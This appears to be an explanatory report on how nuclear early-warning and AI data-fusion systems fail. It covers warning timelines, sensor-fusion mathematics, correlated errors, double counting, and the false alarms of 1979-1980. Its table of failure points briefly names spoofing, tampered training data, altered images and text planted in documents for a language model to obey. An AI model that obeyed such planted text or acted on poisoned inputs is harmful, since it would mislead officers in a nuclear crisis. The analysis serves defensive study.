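# How AI Data-Fusion and Early-Warning Systems Fail: Bad Data, Spoofed Signals and Cyberattacks in a Crisis

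## What warning and data-fusion systems do

An early-warning system is a network of sensors, communication links and command posts that detects an attack soon enough for people to respond. The systems with the highest stakes detect nuclear missiles. The United States and Russia operate satellites that detect the heat of a rocket launch and ground radars that track what the rocket carries. China is developing its own system. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, it would let China fire back before an enemy's first strike detonates.

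No single sensor can show that an attack is under way. A satellite registers heat, a radar registers an echo, an analyst reads an intercepted message, and someone has to work out whether all of it belongs to one event. Data fusion combines such reports into one estimate of what is happening, and the computer or post that does this is called a fusion center. *Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman, White and colleagues, 2023) defines fusion more broadly, as any use of data to work out the state of something, from a radio pulse to a military campaign.

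The American warning chain is the best documented. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which the president learns of an attack and gives orders to nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that NC3 includes more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

### One warning, minute by minute

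If Russia fired a land-based missile at the United States, its engines would burn for four to seven minutes, and an infrared satellite would detect the hot exhaust plume about one minute after launch, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (Reuters, 2024) lists six Space-Based Infrared System satellites doing this work from geostationary orbit. The Space Force retired the last two of their predecessors, the Defense Support Program satellites, to a graveyard orbit in September 2026, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). It is preparing to field a new generation.

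The infrared data then go to a ground station, which turns them into an event report. The most detailed public account of this step is an instruction that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which directs US nuclear forces) issued in 2011 and later released with redactions. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, warns that newer procedures may have replaced parts of it but argues that the basic design still holds. In that design, the main station, at Buckley in Colorado, sends event data in parallel over a fast line that an attack could cut and a slower one built to survive. The receiving computer has to recognize and discard the second copy.

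By minute four, officers at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, must rate their confidence that the threat is real as none, medium or high. For most launches, the process ends there. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley and hundreds in a day during recent wars. According to a Cold War-era account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the NORAD command director would contact sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a conference call, and would then tell everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America.

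If confidence is medium or high, the president hears of the warning between minutes 4 and 9. The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options at around minute 9 or 10. Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15, and computers refine the predicted impact areas. In Blair's account, the president must decide by about minute 17 so that American land-based missiles can leave their silos before Russian warheads arrive. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president has less time to weigh the options, two to three minutes at best.

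A submarine can fire from much closer. A common rough estimate of the flight time from waters near the coast is 10 to 15 minutes. The right-hand column below applies Blair's steps to a 12-minute flight. It is simple arithmetic and does not describe any official procedure.

| Step | Land-based missile: minutes after launch (Blair) | Submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
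| Satellite detects the plume | 1 | 1 |
| Officers give a first confidence level | 4 | 4 |
| Staff notify the president | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| STRATCOM commander briefs the president | 9–10 | 9–10 |
| Ground radars confirm the track | 10–15 | Probably sooner, if a coastal radar faces the launch area |
| President decides | By 17 | Too late at this pace |
| US land-based missiles launch | 22–27 | Too late at this pace |
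| Warheads arrive | 27–30 | 12 |

The president has even less time to decide than the table suggests. A 1975 RAND report in a National Security Archive (2019) collection estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. If the incoming missile takes 12 minutes, the president must decide by minute five, one minute after the first confidence report. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history in the same collection favored a "fire on warning" doctrine as the answer to submarine strikes on missile fields.

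This deadline exists because an enemy can target the silos. Submarines at sea can wait, and in Blair's timeline American submarines start firing at minute 35 or later, after the first Russian warheads have detonated.

### Dual phenomenology

The main structural safeguard in this chain is dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors working on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, must confirm a missile warning. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. A flock of birds or a satellite may return a radar echo without producing the hot exhaust that an infrared sensor detects.

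Two infrared satellites do not meet the rule because both measure heat, so a heat source that fools one could fool the other. STRATCOM still wants two of them watching the same area from different angles, which it calls stereo coverage, because the second view helps locate the missile in three dimensions.

Public accounts differ on when the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Jamestown Foundation places the requirement later, before a retaliatory launch. Blair's timeline fits the later placement, since the president is already on the line when the radars first detect anything. If Blair is right, the rule applies to the launch decision, but the president may still spend several minutes planning a response to something that only one kind of sensor has detected.

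Coverage also has gaps. STRATCOM rates the infrared and radar systems separately by how much of a defined threat area each covers. Green means 75 percent or more, and red means less than 25 percent. A system rated green can therefore leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered. A launch from an area that only one system covers cannot get the second confirmation.

### False alarms and missed attacks

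A warning system can raise a false alarm, which warns of a threat that does not exist, or miss an attack by warning too late or not at all. Any detector working on noisy data trades one error against the other. Lowering the heat threshold catches more dim missiles but also picks up more glare and other clutter, while raising it excludes more of both. STRATCOM acknowledges in its instruction that operators can adjust the balance, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." Because real attacks are so rare, most alarms from even a very accurate detector can be false.

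The United States uses many of the same satellites for two kinds of warning that balance speed and accuracy differently. Short-range missiles aimed at troops in a war zone arrive so quickly that regional commanders have chosen what they call "assured" warning. They want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, since a false report usually just means that soldiers take shelter unnecessarily. For an attack on the American homeland, STRATCOM demands warning that is accurate and unambiguous as well as timely. Hayes finds that demand unrealistic. He argues that real information usually arrives in degraded form, and that a system built on the assumption of unambiguous data is probably "misleading if not delusional."

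In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which prevents accidental releases. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce that to one. Hayes points out that the regional and strategic systems share sensors and ground stations, so a fault in the shared equipment can affect both.

STRATCOM's list of reporting errors includes two that fall between a false alarm and a missed attack, because the operator reports a real launch but describes it incorrectly. An operator can report one missile under two track numbers, so that users see two missiles. An operator can also miscategorize a missile, for example by reporting a regional missile as a strategic one.

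Warning sensors may miss some attacks entirely. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast to go undetected for their whole flight. Hayes doubts that a system designed to detect ballistic missiles can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones.

### From signal to threat

Engineers usually divide fusion into levels, following a model that a group of US defense laboratories and agencies, the Joint Directors of Laboratories, drew up in the late 1980s. Each level estimates a different kind of thing. In the missile case they work roughly as follows:

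- Signal (level 0): is this bright patch in the infrared data a rocket plume or a reflection?
- Object (level 1): where is the missile, how fast is it moving, and what type is it?
- Situation (level 2): how do the objects relate to one another? Do ten launches from three places form one salvo?
- Threat (level 3): what will happen next, where will the warheads land, and what is the other side trying to do?

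Level 4 covers the system's own condition, such as whether its sensors are aligned. Steinberg and colleagues, who include several of the model's developers, now prefer "scenario" or "impact" to "threat" for level 3, because many uses of data fusion involve no enemy. They also insist that the levels need not be processed in numerical order. A judgment about the situation can help classify an object, which is useful when that judgment is right. But a system that has already assessed an attack as likely, or an officer who expects one, may classify an ambiguous track as a missile.

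The hardest step lies between objects and situations. In a keynote paper of 2006, Steinberg, in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, explained why with a homely example: knowing that someone is healthy, wealthy and wise does not tell you whom that person has married. A relationship is a separate fact, and data about each party alone will not generally supply it. Steinberg writes each unit of information as

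η = (r, x₁, …, xₙ, h, k, p)

where r is a relation, the x's are the things it connects, h is the place, k the time and p the probability that the relation holds. One of the x's can itself be another such unit. This lets the system represent a statement like "with probability 0.6, commander A believes that B is about to attack".

Sensors cannot directly measure most of these relations, so the system has to infer them using rules. One of Steinberg's examples infers "x and y are cooperating" from "x and y are communicating". That is often true, but two units may also exchange messages because one is warning the other off. Any error in the rule carries over into every judgment that relies on it.

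### Detecting a launch and predicting intent

Steinberg adopts a definition of threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent. Sensors do well on the first two because they can show that a missile exists and that its path leads to North America. They cannot detect intent directly. Once a missile is in flight, its course is a good indication of the launch's purpose, though it cannot rule out an accident or an unauthorized launch. Before a launch, assessing the threat is mostly a matter of judging intent from troop movements, intercepted messages and politics.

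STRATCOM defines strategic warning as notice that an enemy may be about to start hostilities. It could come minutes or days ahead, probably from intelligence sources. Tactical warning is notice that an attack has already begun. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a genuine threat.

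The two tasks also differ in how well engineers can test them. Countries launch rockets often, so engineers can compare a launch detector's output with known events. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers have no real cases for training or testing a model that predicts one. They have to use simulations, exercises and conventional wars instead, and it is hard to say how reliably a model that scores well on those would predict a nuclear attack.

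### Where machine learning stands in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) traces automation and AI in nuclear operations back decades. Saltini and colleagues describe how algorithms in the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, the network that carries strategic warnings, analyze sensor data and characterize possible threats. The warning system generates alerts when the data cross preset thresholds. None of this requires machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples.

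There is less evidence that these systems use machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* says that early-warning sensors already use "simpler forms of AI" and that decision-support tools are a possible next step. Agahi describes today's warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data, and mentions Northrop Grumman's work in 2024 on machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks.

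General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to modernizing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but that people would still make decisions on nuclear use. Air Force and Space Force officials described a similar approach in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, with humans "in or at least on the loop".

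Much of the rest is inference. Saltini and colleagues, for example, expect AI in the next version of a Navy data link, although they note that its maker, BAE Systems, does not mention AI. They explain that large parts of NC3 are classified, so they had to draw inferences from open sources. It is not publicly known whether a learned model already contributes to the confidence level that officers report at minute four, or what the error rates of any such model are.

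### A specification for an AI fusion engine

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, published a detailed call for companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", with responses due by September 24. DIU says existing tools do poorly at telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping threat models current.

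DIU lists inputs from every level of fusion: live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software would correlate them automatically, attribute events to specific actors and find "predictive threat behaviors far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone." A single product would therefore go well beyond detection, turning raw signals into forecasts of what an adversary will do.

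The software would show its outputs to operators on visual displays and send them to other computers over fast machine-to-machine links "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Alerts would carry confidence scores, and DIU wants them to support workflows in which an analyst takes part in each decision, workflows in which a human supervises and can step in, and fully automated workflows. DIU also wants the software to show how it reached its results and where its data came from.

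DIU requires data to appear on a display or in a query within 5 seconds of arrival, with an objective of 2 seconds. The system should handle about 20 to 30 megabytes a minute and bursts of up to 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times the normal load. DIU gives no such figures for accuracy. It asks for documentation that would let the government evaluate the models, and it favors companies that can show better accuracy than existing systems, but it sets no maximum rate of false alarms or missed attacks. It also sets no standard for calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A system could therefore meet the request for a confidence score by marking alerts "90 percent" even if fewer than nine in ten of them turned out to be true.

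The 5-second limit is short compared with the three minutes between detection and the first confidence report in Blair's timeline, where satellites pass on their data at once. Software that saves a few seconds of processing would barely shorten that interval. It would save significant time only if officers trusted its score enough to do less checking of their own.

The request describes a prototype that companies had yet to build, and it does not mention nuclear command. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the prototype in missile defense, where operators short of interceptors must decide quickly which targets to engage. That may well be its first use. But its sensors and intelligence sources overlap with those of strategic warning, and its design gives a fair idea of what an AI-based warning chain would look like.

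### Where failures enter the chain

| Link | What can go wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Breakdown or natural look-alikes; spoofing (a false signal that the sensor accepts as genuine); jamming (noise that drowns out the real signal) | False alarms from look-alikes and spoofing; missed attacks from jamming; either from breakdown |
| Communication lines | Faulty hardware, test data on a live channel, an intruder who changes or blocks messages | Phantom missiles, duplicates or silence |
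| Signal and object recognition | Data unlike those the model learned from; tampered training data; images altered to mislead the model | A real missile dismissed, or a harmless object labeled a missile |
| Fusion center | One fault that affects several supposedly independent sensors; a captured sensor that sends plausible lies | Agreement that looks like confirmation |
| Situation and threat assessment | Outdated databases, biased sources, text planted in documents for a language model to obey | A wrong judgment about who is acting and why |
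| Officers and leaders | Too little time; automation bias (accepting a machine's output over contrary evidence) | An earlier error passes through unchecked |

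## How evidence from several sensors is combined, and when agreement misleads

Dual phenomenology prevents false alarms only if the two sensors err independently. When an infrared satellite and a radar both report a missile, officers have much stronger evidence than either sensor gives alone, unless something other than a missile caused both reports. Statisticians worked out rules for weighing such evidence decades ago, but the numbers required to apply them are hard to find, especially the chance that both sensors go wrong together.

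### Bayes' rule and rare attacks

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. Suppose a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of occasions without an attack. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 0.99 / 0.001, or 990.

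Suppose also that the prior, meaning the chance of an attack before the alarm, was one in a million. One alarm raises that chance to only about 0.1 percent, because false alarms far outnumber real detections. In a billion occasions, there would be about 1,000 real attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990, and about a million false alarms.

These figures are only illustrative, because real error rates are mostly secret and nobody knows the prior. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy". Historically, though, alarms have far outnumbered attacks. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983 to evaluate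 possible warnings. No more than two a year led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference, and none involved a real attack.

### Combining yes-or-no reports

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for a fusion center that receives a yes or a no from each sensor. The center computes

S = log(prior odds) + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

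and declares an attack if S exceeds a threshold. If sensor i detects attacks with probability dᵢ and false-alarms with probability fᵢ, its weight wᵢ is log(dᵢ / fᵢ) when it raises an alarm and log((1 − dᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)) when it stays silent. This is Bayes' rule with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

In base-10 logarithms, the prior in the example contributes −6, each alarm +3 and each silence −2. Two alarms bring the total to zero, which means even odds, or about a 50 percent chance of attack. If a third sensor that should have detected the attack stays silent, the total falls to −2 and the chance to about 1 percent.

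Many systems use simpler voting rules. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, gives formulas for their error rates when sensors err independently. For the sensors in the example, they give:

| Rule for declaring an attack | False alarms per million quiet occasions | Missed attacks per 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1,000 | 100 |
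| Either of two sensors | 1,999 | 1 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 | 199 |
| Any two of three sensors | 3 | 3 |

Dual phenomenology corresponds to requiring alarms from both of two sensors, which cuts false alarms a thousandfold but roughly doubles missed attacks. The two-of-three rule appears to balance these errors well, but it needs a third independent sensor. It also gives no weight to the third sensor's silence, so two alarms would count as an attack even when the third sensor is silent and the chance of an attack is only about 1 percent.

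*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Chair-Varshney rule is optimal only if the fusion center knows each sensor's error rates and the sensors err independently of one another, both when there is an attack and when there is not. Even then, the rule makes the best use only of yes-or-no reports, which don't distinguish a faint signal from a strong one. Graded reports preserve more of that information but take more bandwidth. The "none, medium or high" confidence levels in the American warning chain are a coarse form of graded report.

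The error rates also have to include errors introduced by the communication link. Abdelkader and colleagues give a formula for a link that randomly flips some reports. If it flips 1 percent of them, the false-alarm rate at the fusion center rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent, and the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 990 to 89. Two alarms over such links imply a 0.8 percent chance of attack, but a fusion center that still used the sensors' original error rates would calculate 50 percent.

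### Setting the threshold

Each sensor needs its own threshold for turning a measurement into an alarm. Suppose measurements of background noise and of real missiles both follow bell curves of the same width. Engineers could then lower the example sensor's threshold until it missed only 0.1 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent, but false alarms would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Each alarm would also be weaker evidence of an attack, because its likelihood ratio would fall from 990 to about 100. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows the detection rate for each false-alarm rate. Changing the threshold only moves a sensor along its curve, so reducing both errors at once requires a better sensor or better processing.

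The fusion center has to choose a threshold too. In the Bayesian version that Kallas describes, it declares an attack when the combined likelihood ratio exceeds

(odds against an attack) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack)

if correct decisions cost nothing. With odds of a million to one and equal costs, the threshold is about 1,000,000. Two independent alarms give 990 × 990 = 980,100, which falls just short. If a missed attack were 100 times as costly, the threshold would drop to 10,000 and two alarms would easily pass it. The decision therefore depends on a ratio of two catastrophes that no one can measure.

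The Neyman-Pearson method requires neither a prior probability of attack nor weights for false alarms and missed attacks. Designers set the highest false-alarm rate they will tolerate, then detect as many attacks as they can within that limit. This is practical, but it does not give an officer the probability of an attack once the alarm sounds.

A third approach, Abraham Wald's sequential test, uses two thresholds. The system declares an attack if the evidence rises above the upper threshold, dismisses the report if it falls below the lower one, and otherwise collects more data. On average this takes fewer observations than a fixed-length test, but poor data can keep the system between the thresholds indefinitely. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models a similar choice for an intelligence analyst, who can alert a leader now or wait to learn more. The right choice depends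 partly on how much time the leader needs to respond. When only a few minutes are available, waiting can make the warning come too late to act on.

### When two alarms share a cause

The 50 percent figure for two alarms depends on multiplying 990 by 990, which is valid only if the sensors' false alarms are independent. Suppose both sensors pass their data through the same faulty software, and the second gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when the first one does. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.1, or 9.9, instead of 990, and the chance of attack after both alarms is about 1 percent.

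The table shows how the result changes with this overlap and with the prior, which rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 in a crisis.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, prior of 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of attack, prior of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 9% |
| Two alarms, independent | 50% | 99% |
| Two alarms; second sensor false-alarms 1% of the time when the first does | 9% | 91% |
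| Two alarms; second sensor false-alarms 10% of the time when the first does | 1% | 50% |
| Two alarms; second sensor false-alarms every time the first does | 0.1% | 9% |

An overlap of 10 percent corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1, which statisticians would usually call weak. Such an overlap is also hard to detect in testing. Engineers should expect one joint false alarm in 10,000 quiet occasions, but more than a third of tests that size would produce none. Engineers might well conclude that the sensors were independent.

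A small doubt about independence matters almost as much as a known fault. If engineers think there is a 10 percent chance of the shared software fault, and that the sensors are otherwise independent, two alarms imply about an 8 percent chance of attack. The fault makes a joint false alarm 100 times more likely, so even a small chance of it accounts for most of the expected joint false alarms.

A shared fault weakens the evidence from disagreement less than the evidence from agreement. If the first sensor raises an alarm and the second stays silent, the silence cuts the odds of attack about 100-fold when the sensors are independent and 90-fold when they share the fault. A second sensor can therefore be more reliable for ruling out an attack than for confirming one. This holds only if the second sensor is working properly and covers the area, since silence from a radar that faces the wrong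 way is not evidence.

In principle, the fusion center can correct for correlation. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair-Varshney rule to sensors whose errors are related. The extended rule uses correlations among every pair of sensors, every group of three and so on. Ten sensors would require 1,013 correlations for quiet periods and another 1,013 for attacks. Engineers can estimate some of the first set from experience, but they have no data from nuclear attacks to estimate the second. An intruder can also create correlation deliberately. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues proved in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) that an intruder who controls half the sensors can leave the fusion center with nothing but its prior.

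### How a crisis changes the same evidence

In the table, the two alarms with a 10 percent overlap imply a 1 percent chance of attack in calm times and a 50 percent chance in a crisis, even though the sensor reports are the same. This is a correct use of Bayes' rule if the crisis has made an attack 100 times more likely, but there is no record of past attacks to check that number against.

Barrett and colleagues quote Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Political tension and one false alarm could therefore have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way. In the example, intelligence should get the same weight as an alarm only if it raised the odds of attack 990-fold, to about one in 1,000. Even then, one alarm would raise the chance to only 50 percent.

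The rules became even looser in a crisis. One sensor system was enough for high confidence, and NORAD could treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack if it presumed the cause was hostile, so an ordinary breakdown could have counted as evidence. Russian procedures also allowed a missile-attack signal based on radar alone, although the criteria for identifying targets could then be stricter. Barrett and colleagues assume that these procedures have applied since about 1975. It is not publicly known whether they still apply.

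Counting intelligence as a sensor also risks counting the crisis twice, because leaders already know about it. Suppose the crisis raises the odds of attack 100-fold and one sensor raises an alarm. The correct chance of attack is 9 percent. If the warning center includes the crisis in its confidence level, and a leader treats that level as sensor evidence alone and then adjusts for the crisis again, the leader's estimate will be 91 percent.

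### Double counting and covariance intersection

That leader has made an error called double counting, which means treating one piece of information as two because it arrived by two routes. In the example, counting a single alarm twice raises the leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, although no one has learned anything new.

Exact copies, such as the duplicate messages that STRATCOM's computer discards, are easy to catch. Repeated evidence is harder to spot once a regional post has merged a satellite report into its own assessment and passed that on. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, adds that two data streams can overlap because they rely on the same map or the same prior.

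*State Estimation* (2026) shows how quickly counting the same evidence repeatedly can make a system overconfident. Two computers start with the same estimate of an object's position and take turns sending it to each other. Each treats what it receives as new, independent evidence. If the typical error starts at 10 kilometers, one computer reports an error of 2.8 kilometers after five exchanges, although the estimated position has not moved and is no more accurate. If the exchanges continue, the stated error shrinks toward zero, and eventually even a good new measurement can barely change the estimate.

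If the fusion center can identify the data that reports share, it can subtract the duplicate. Suppose two posts each combine the same satellite measurement with a measurement from their own radar, and each of the three measurements has one unit of precision. Engineers define precision as one divided by the variance, the square of the typical error, because the precisions of independent measurements then add. Each post's report therefore has two units. Adding the reports gives four units, but there are only three measurements, so the center should subtract the satellite's unit once.

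Often the center does not know what the reports share. Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates safely in that case. It replaces the sum of the precisions with a weighted average:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two estimates, P is the variance of the result, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. When position has several dimensions, covariance matrices replace the variances, which gives the method its name. As long as the variance given for each input is not too small, the result is never overconfident, however the errors in the two estimates are correlated.

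Covariance intersection loses some precision. For the two posts, it gives two units instead of the correct three, so the stated error is about 22 percent larger than it needs to be. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes a case with a larger loss, in which two fully independent estimates each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion would correctly give 0.5, but covariance intersection stays at 1, which is no better than using one sensor alone.

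The loss is smaller relative to the benefit when sensors complement each other. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 1 kilometer north-south and 10 kilometers east-west, and the other is the reverse. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates would give an error of about 1 kilometer in both directions. Covariance intersection gives 1.4 kilometers, still far better overall than either sensor alone. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter bound for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, better methods may exist. *State Estimation* also describes a "split" version that applies the cautious treatment only to the part of the error that might be shared.

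Applying the same caution to yes-or-no alarms would mean averaging their weights instead of adding them. Two alarms would then count as one, and the estimated chance of attack would stay at 0.1 percent even if the sensors were independent. Full protection against double counting would therefore remove the benefit of dual phenomenology and could lead officers to dismiss a real attack.

### Matching tracks to objects

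Before combining two reports, the fusion center has to decide whether they describe the same object. It typically predicts where each known object should be and accepts a new measurement as a match if it falls within a set distance, called a gate.

Suppose a satellite correctly places two missiles at 0 and 10 kilometers along a line, while a radar with a constant 6-kilometer offset places them at 6 and 16. If the center matches only reports within 5 kilometers of each other (a 5-kilometer gate), it pairs the radar's report at 6 with the satellite's at 10, which come from different missiles. The center then counts three missiles instead of two, with one "confirmed" and two unconfirmed.

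Very small faults can cause offsets of this size. A long-range missile travels at roughly 7 kilometers per second, so a difference of 0.9 seconds between clocks is enough. An error of one hundredth of a degree in the aim of a satellite 36,000 kilometers up is also enough. Collecting more measurements increases the center's confidence in the wrong position without correcting it, because every measurement has the same offset.

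A wider gate would fix this example but would also let in unrelated objects. If a radar picks up 20 stray echoes scattered at random over 1,000 kilometers, the chance that at least one falls within 10 kilometers of any given point is 33 percent. With a gate of 20 kilometers, the chance is 56 percent. If glare then caused a satellite to report a missile, an unrelated radar echo could appear to confirm it.

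The prediction can also be wrong. *State Estimation* gives the example of a tracker that assumes constant speed while the object accelerates. A missile accelerating at 30 meters per second squared would be 1.5 kilometers from its predicted position after 10 seconds. If that puts it outside the gate, the center may start a second track for the same missile. One remedy is to run several motion models at once and give more weight to those that fit the data best.

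Even correctly matched tracks are not fully independent. Zarei and Chhabra point out that tracks of the same object have correlated errors because the object's unpredictable movements affect them all. They estimate this correlation and use it when combining the tracks.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends checking whether the gaps between a system's predictions and its measurements are as large as expected. If they are persistently larger, the designers may have overlooked a correlation or a timing error. But a gate rejects the measurements with the largest gaps, so a check that uses only accepted matches can miss the errors engineers most need to find.

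### Why learned models can ignore a sensor

The Chair-Varshney rule shows explicitly how much each sensor counts. A neural network that combines sensors learns this from examples and stores it across its many internal weights. Most public evidence on how such networks behave comes from vehicles. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) studied systems that combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They write that the learned weights that determine how much each sensor is trusted are "neither characterized nor auditable".

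Reliability depended heavily on the object. The camera alone detected 16.8 percent of traffic cones but only 2.9 percent of trucks, regardless of distance. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 meters, a range where designers usually rely on lidar. A single reliability figure for each sensor would have hidden both patterns.

Training can also make a network neglect a sensor. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. If one sensor provides more complete data, the part of the network that handles it tends to improve first and soon accounts for most of the correct answers, which leaves little error to drive learning from the other sensors. *Scalable Multimodal Beam Alignment in V2X* (2026), on vehicles that use sensor data to aim radio beams, describes this effect and counters it by withholding some of the dominant sensor's data during training. *Balancing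 Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) warns that the imbalance can make a combined model perform worse than a model trained on one sensor.

The same could happen in missile warning. Infrared satellites detect launches around the world, while each ground radar detects only what crosses its field of view, so training data would probably contain many more infrared examples. A model could receive both kinds of data, rely almost entirely on infrared and produce a single score that officers mistake for confirmation by two sensors. The vehicle studies make this plausible because the training methods are similar, but they cannot show how often it would happen in a warning system.

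Engineers can test whether a model relies too heavily on one sensor by removing or changing that sensor's data and checking whether the model's score moves. They can also keep a separate detector for each sensor and combine the results with an explicit rule, which lets officers see when the sensors disagree. Without such measures, an attacker might need to fool only the sensor the model relies on.

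## False warnings from faulty hardware, software and tests

In November 1979 and June 1980, American officers saw hundreds of Soviet missiles on their screens although no satellite or radar had detected an attack. A test program caused the first false warning, and a faulty computer chip caused the second. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite registered sunlight as rocket flames, and the computers correctly passed on the satellite's false report.

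### How common the alarms were

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted the conference calls that four command posts held to evaluate warnings. The posts were NORAD; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup post in Maryland.

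| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference (brings in senior officers and starts steps to protect forces) | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference (brings in the president) | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about seven conferences a day, and about two a week concerned a possible threat. Every routine conference followed either a real sensor detection or a change in the sensors' setup. False data from computers and communications equipment were much rarer. NORAD staff guessed that such errors occurred two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of them before June 1980.

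Equipment and test faults caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. Officers dealt with odd sensor readings every day, which may be why so few of those readings led to a conference. They had little practice with computers falsely reporting a mass attack.

The other two conferences began with real objects. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his boss, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that one of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the duty officer should have started a more urgent conference call than the one that took place, and included Brzezinski and the secretary of defense.

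In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. According to a White House memo in the National Security Archive's collection, the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Five minutes later, officers had determined that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

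On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The attack looked real because it was a scenario for testing the warning system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the display as having the signature of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

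Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites had detected no launches, and the radars that should have detected the missiles were working normally and had found none.

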